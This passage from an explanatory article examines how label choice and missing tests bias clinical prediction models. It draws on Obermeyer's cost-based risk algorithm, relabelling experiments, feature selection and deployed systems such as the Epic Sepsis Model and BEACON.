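The researchers had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The program predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that mistrust, discrimination and barriers such as transport and work reduced the care Black patients received.

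Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the program automatically selected patients for extra help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The program was biased even though it did not use race as an input, because predicting cost accurately meant underestimating Black patients' needs.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of information, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model rated highest. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

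| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group, and that group accounted for about 40% more of the illness.

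A more widely quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients selected for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, data that no model could have in advance.

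The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. After the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors corrected much less of the bias than choosing patients by predicted illness would have. They could decide whether to enrol many of the patients the program flagged, and 19.2% of those who joined were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted illness had been chosen.

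Developers who have only cost labels can still reduce the damage by choosing inputs carefully. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the same data to train two models to predict cost. One used all 150 available inputs, and the other left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who later had at least three chronic illnesses, and more Black patients. Past costs help to predict future costs, but they can lead a model to select people who use a lot of care rather than people who need it.

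The same reasoning applies to missing tests. If a patient's type of insurance affects whether a doctor orders a culture but doesn't otherwise help predict infection, a model trained on culture results will usually be better without insurance type as an input. But a developer has to judge whether insurance type helps predict infection, because the records don't show who was really infected.

### Why better annotators would not help

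Neither of these problems comes from careless or prejudiced annotators. A more diverse team could check every laboratory result and hospital bill and find no errors. Doctors reviewing untested patients' charts might recognise some missed infections from a fever or a prescription, but they would depend on what the original doctor noticed and wrote down. The reviewers in the High-STEACS trial had a similar difficulty with women who had not had an angiogram.

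The two problems need different fixes. A developer who has used cost in place of illness can choose another label, often from existing records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the AEquity method could identify the least biased of the three labels in Obermeyer's data from 1,024 patients. When tests are missing, the developer already has the right label, infection, but doesn't know its value for some of the patients who matter most.

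Changing the label to fix the first problem can also introduce the second. Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic illnesses from diagnoses in the records, and patients must see a doctor to be diagnosed. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so the count may have missed more of their illness. The researchers also compared laboratory measurements, such as blood sugar, and found that Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same score, but these measurements also exist only for patients who were tested.

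The most direct way to learn about untested patients is to test some of them at random, but this takes many tests. In the invented example, suppose doctors tested 2,000 people in each group and left 8,000 in each untested. Among the untested, 100 people in group A and 150 in group B would be infected. Testing 1,000 of them at random from each group would find about 12 infections in group A and 19 in group B, a difference that chance could easily produce. A hospital would need about 4,000 tests in each group to have a reasonable chance of detecting the gap.

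Reviewers can at least ask how the labels were produced. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, want ethics committees and journals to check whether a label reflects disease or only access to testing. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, present an earlier checklist that covers whether developers measured the outcome in the same way for every group. They applied it to four common models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. All four predict the use of care, which depends partly on insurance and willingness to seek help. The checklist identifies a risk of bias but doesn't measure how many patients it affects.

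### Models already in hospitals

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. These figures are evidence of weak checking rather than of bias from missing tests, because they don't compare racial groups.

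*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes BEACON, a deployed system that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure. Its logs suggested that it partly used how recently doctors had ordered laboratory tests as a sign of how worried they were. This can be useful because doctors often order tests when a patient is getting worse. But if doctors test one group less often than equally ill patients in other groups, a model that relies on test timing may underestimate that group's risk, even if its training labels were correct.

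The logs also showed a gap of 0.311 between women's and men's AUC for circulatory failure during one 18-day period, which briefly crossed the system's warning threshold. A short spike may be due to chance or an unusual mix of patients, and it doesn't show that testing was the cause. Chang and Wiens recommend running a corrected model alongside doctors before relying on it. That trial would still have to test some patients whom neither the doctors nor the model considered at risk, or it would miss the same infections.
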